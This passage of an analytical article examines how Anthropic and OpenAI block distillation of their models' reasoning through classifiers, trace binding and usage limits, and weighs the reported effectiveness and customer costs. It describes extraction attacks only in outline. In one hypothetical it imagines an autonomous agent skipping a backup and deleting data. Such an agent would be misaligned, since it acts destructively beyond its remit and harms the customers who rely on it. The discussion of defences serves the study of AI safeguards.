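For several of these models, the API also drops any thinking block sent from an account that isn't linked to the one it came from, then continues without it. Anthropic says this helps prevent a leaked transcript from exposing any private information in the thinking blocks, and makes it harder for distillers whose accounts have been closed to continue with their old transcripts elsewhere. Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

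According to O'Shei, OpenAI's version always drops the reasoning when a user or program edits an earlier message. OpenAI has also added classifiers that check whether a model has copied its reasoning into the text it passes to outside tools. The caller receives the text only after this check.

Anthropic blocks extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, which is partly a monitor because it examines requests as well as responses. Accounts that keep attempting extraction get stricter usage limits. Neither company's measures distort answers that the customer is allowed to see. They are closer to the restrictions OpenAI and Google placed on their APIs in 2024 than to methods such as antidistillation sampling.

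### What the changes cost customers

Binding the reasoning to its conversation doesn't affect ordinary chat, and people who use Anthropic's own applications don't need to do anything. It can cause problems for developers whose programs rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, often for good reasons. A program may replace old messages with a summary so that a long task fits within the model's memory, insert a reminder, or change the available tools halfway through.

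Anthropic offers replacements for some of these. One summarises older messages on Anthropic's side and keeps the recent ones word for word, and another lets developers add or remove tools without editing what came before. Both were still in beta when Anthropic described them. Developers can also avoid the errors by dropping the affected blocks, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes, and recommends it only as a stopgap. Leaving the earlier conversation unchanged has a small benefit, because the service can reuse stored work more often, which makes replies faster and cheaper.

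The classifiers can also block legitimate requests. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%, and since 24 September 2026 it has charged for requests blocked by safeguards that meet this standard. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that a customer can therefore pay for a legitimate request and get no response from the model.

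The importance of a 0.1% false-positive rate depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million requests, including 1,000 extraction attempts, and the classifier catches every attempt. If it also blocks 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it stops 999 of them. About half of the blocked requests would come from honest customers, although each of those customers would seldom be blocked. If attacks made up a tenth of the traffic, fewer than 1% of the blocked requests would be harmless. Anthropic's figure is an upper limit, so the actual number of harmless requests blocked may be lower.

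According to 许, Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers and gave up what it called meaningful revenue. The company also acknowledged that AI companies often have an incentive not to block distillers, since distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive.

### What the reported reductions can show

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites "early evidence" that the new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, says the number of extracted reasoning tokens is "10 to 100 times lower" than before, which is the same result. An attacker who used to collect a billion tokens would still get between 10 million and 100 million.

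The figure is valuable because it comes from a live service under attack by well-funded competitors, a setting that no laboratory experiment reproduces. But it measures the amount of data, and the harm to the owner depends on how good the copy is. A copy trained on a tenth of the data isn't necessarily ten times worse, or even noticeably worse. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, copies scored no better after 10,000 queries than after 100. The amount of data may matter much more for difficult reasoning, and Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.8 suggests that the kind of data does. However, that experiment compared full traces with summaries, not a large collection of full traces with a small one, so neither its result nor the figure from the live service can be used to calculate the other.

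Anthropic can also count only the attackers it recognises. If some distillers learned to pass for ordinary customers, measured distillation would fall faster than actual distillation. Others may have switched to competitors' models. According to 许, Anthropic itself warns that attackers can turn to models with weaker protection. These companies can change targets quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller who moved to a competitor's model would disappear from Anthropic's figures but might still make a good copy of that model.

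It is also impossible to tell which measure worked, because Anthropic introduced the binding of reasoning, improved its classifiers, tightened usage limits and closed accounts during the same period, and 许 reports a single range for the whole system. The staged introduction could help separate their effects. On Opus 5.5, for instance, only accounts created before 31 August can still edit a conversation, so Anthropic could compare extraction by older and newer accounts. The comparison would be imperfect, because distillers who knew the rule could buy older accounts.

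OpenAI's main figure, published in November in its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, comes from attacks that the company staged itself to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), says that these are averages over internal tests.

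If each attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker who wanted 10,000 traces would have needed about 18,500 attempts against the older model and would need five million, about 270 times as many, against the newer one. Five million suspicious requests are also much easier to notice.

An average can hide a weak point, though. If OpenAI had tried 100 methods equally often, and 99 always failed while one worked a fifth of the time, the average success rate would be 0.2%. But an attacker who found the successful method would use only that one and would need just 50,000 attempts. The highest success rate of any single method would therefore be more informative than the average. It would also help to know whether the testers designed new attacks against the new defences, as Wu and colleagues did against TraintoDefend, or repeated those that had worked on GPT-6 Astra.

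OpenAI's comparison, like Anthropic's, covers more than one change. GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer model, and OpenAI describes its approach as a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The test does not measure copies either. OpenAI's student experiment partly addresses this, as it indicates that exact traces are more useful to an attacker than summaries.

Both companies designed their own defences, chose how to measure them and reported the results. They have a commercial interest in appearing well protected, and Anthropic also used its announcement to urge other companies to adopt similar measures. Their reports are more credible because they include unflattering details, such as the 54.0% success rate against a model that was already on sale and the charges for wrongly blocked requests. Comparing these defences with the published ones would still require independent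 researchers to attack the services and train copies on whatever they obtained.

### Losing a way to check the model

O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning also deprives honest customers of tokens they pay for and need in order to trace what an autonomous system has done. He accepts that a model's written reasoning isn't completely reliable, but argues that it is often the first sign that something is going wrong. For example, an agent may write that it intends to skip a backup because the disk is nearly full. A customer who can read this, rather than only a summary such as "preparing the disk", has a chance to stop the agent before it deletes anything.

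A good summary would mention the missing backup, so the strength of the objection depends on how the service writes its summaries. Customers can't judge the summaries without the original trace. They can still inspect the agent's actions, but the agent may have already done the damage by then.

The companies' published justification is the danger of copies. Anthropic argues that distilled models can acquire powerful capabilities without the safeguards that limit their use in cyberattacks or weapons development. OpenAI, in O'Shei's account, likewise points to the transfer of skills useful for offensive security. This danger is a reason to accept some loss of transparency, but customers still bear that loss, and O'Shei reports no reply from OpenAI on that point. A company could monitor the full traces on its customers' behalf, but customers would have to trust its monitoring. It could instead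 show the traces to verified customers, but anyone who obtained a verified account by fraud could then see them too.

### Whether anyone deliberately spoils the text

The joint advisory goes further than hiding, advising American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the responses are less useful to the attacker. Antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting have a similar aim, but the agencies recommend altering responses only for suspects.

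No reliable source above confirms that a provider has followed this advice. In February, Anthropic wrote that it was developing safeguards "designed to reduce the efficacy of model outputs for illicit distillation" without making the service worse for legitimate customers. It did not describe a method or say that one was in use. The measures 许 and O'Shei describe hide text, block it or tie it to a conversation, but do not distort it.

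According to an unconfirmed report in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a page on a personal wiki, Claude Fable 5 uses a milder intervention, passing queries about distillation to the less capable Opus 4.8. If so, callers who send those queries would get worse training data, but as ordinary answers from a weaker model.

The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that nobody alters text. A provider that announced such a defence would tell attackers what to look for, and they already check their data for countermeasures. But secrecy can harm honest customers. A customer whose account was wrongly under suspicion would receive slightly worse answers with no sign that anything had changed, and might rely on them, whereas a customer whose request is wrongly blocked sees an error and can complain or try again.
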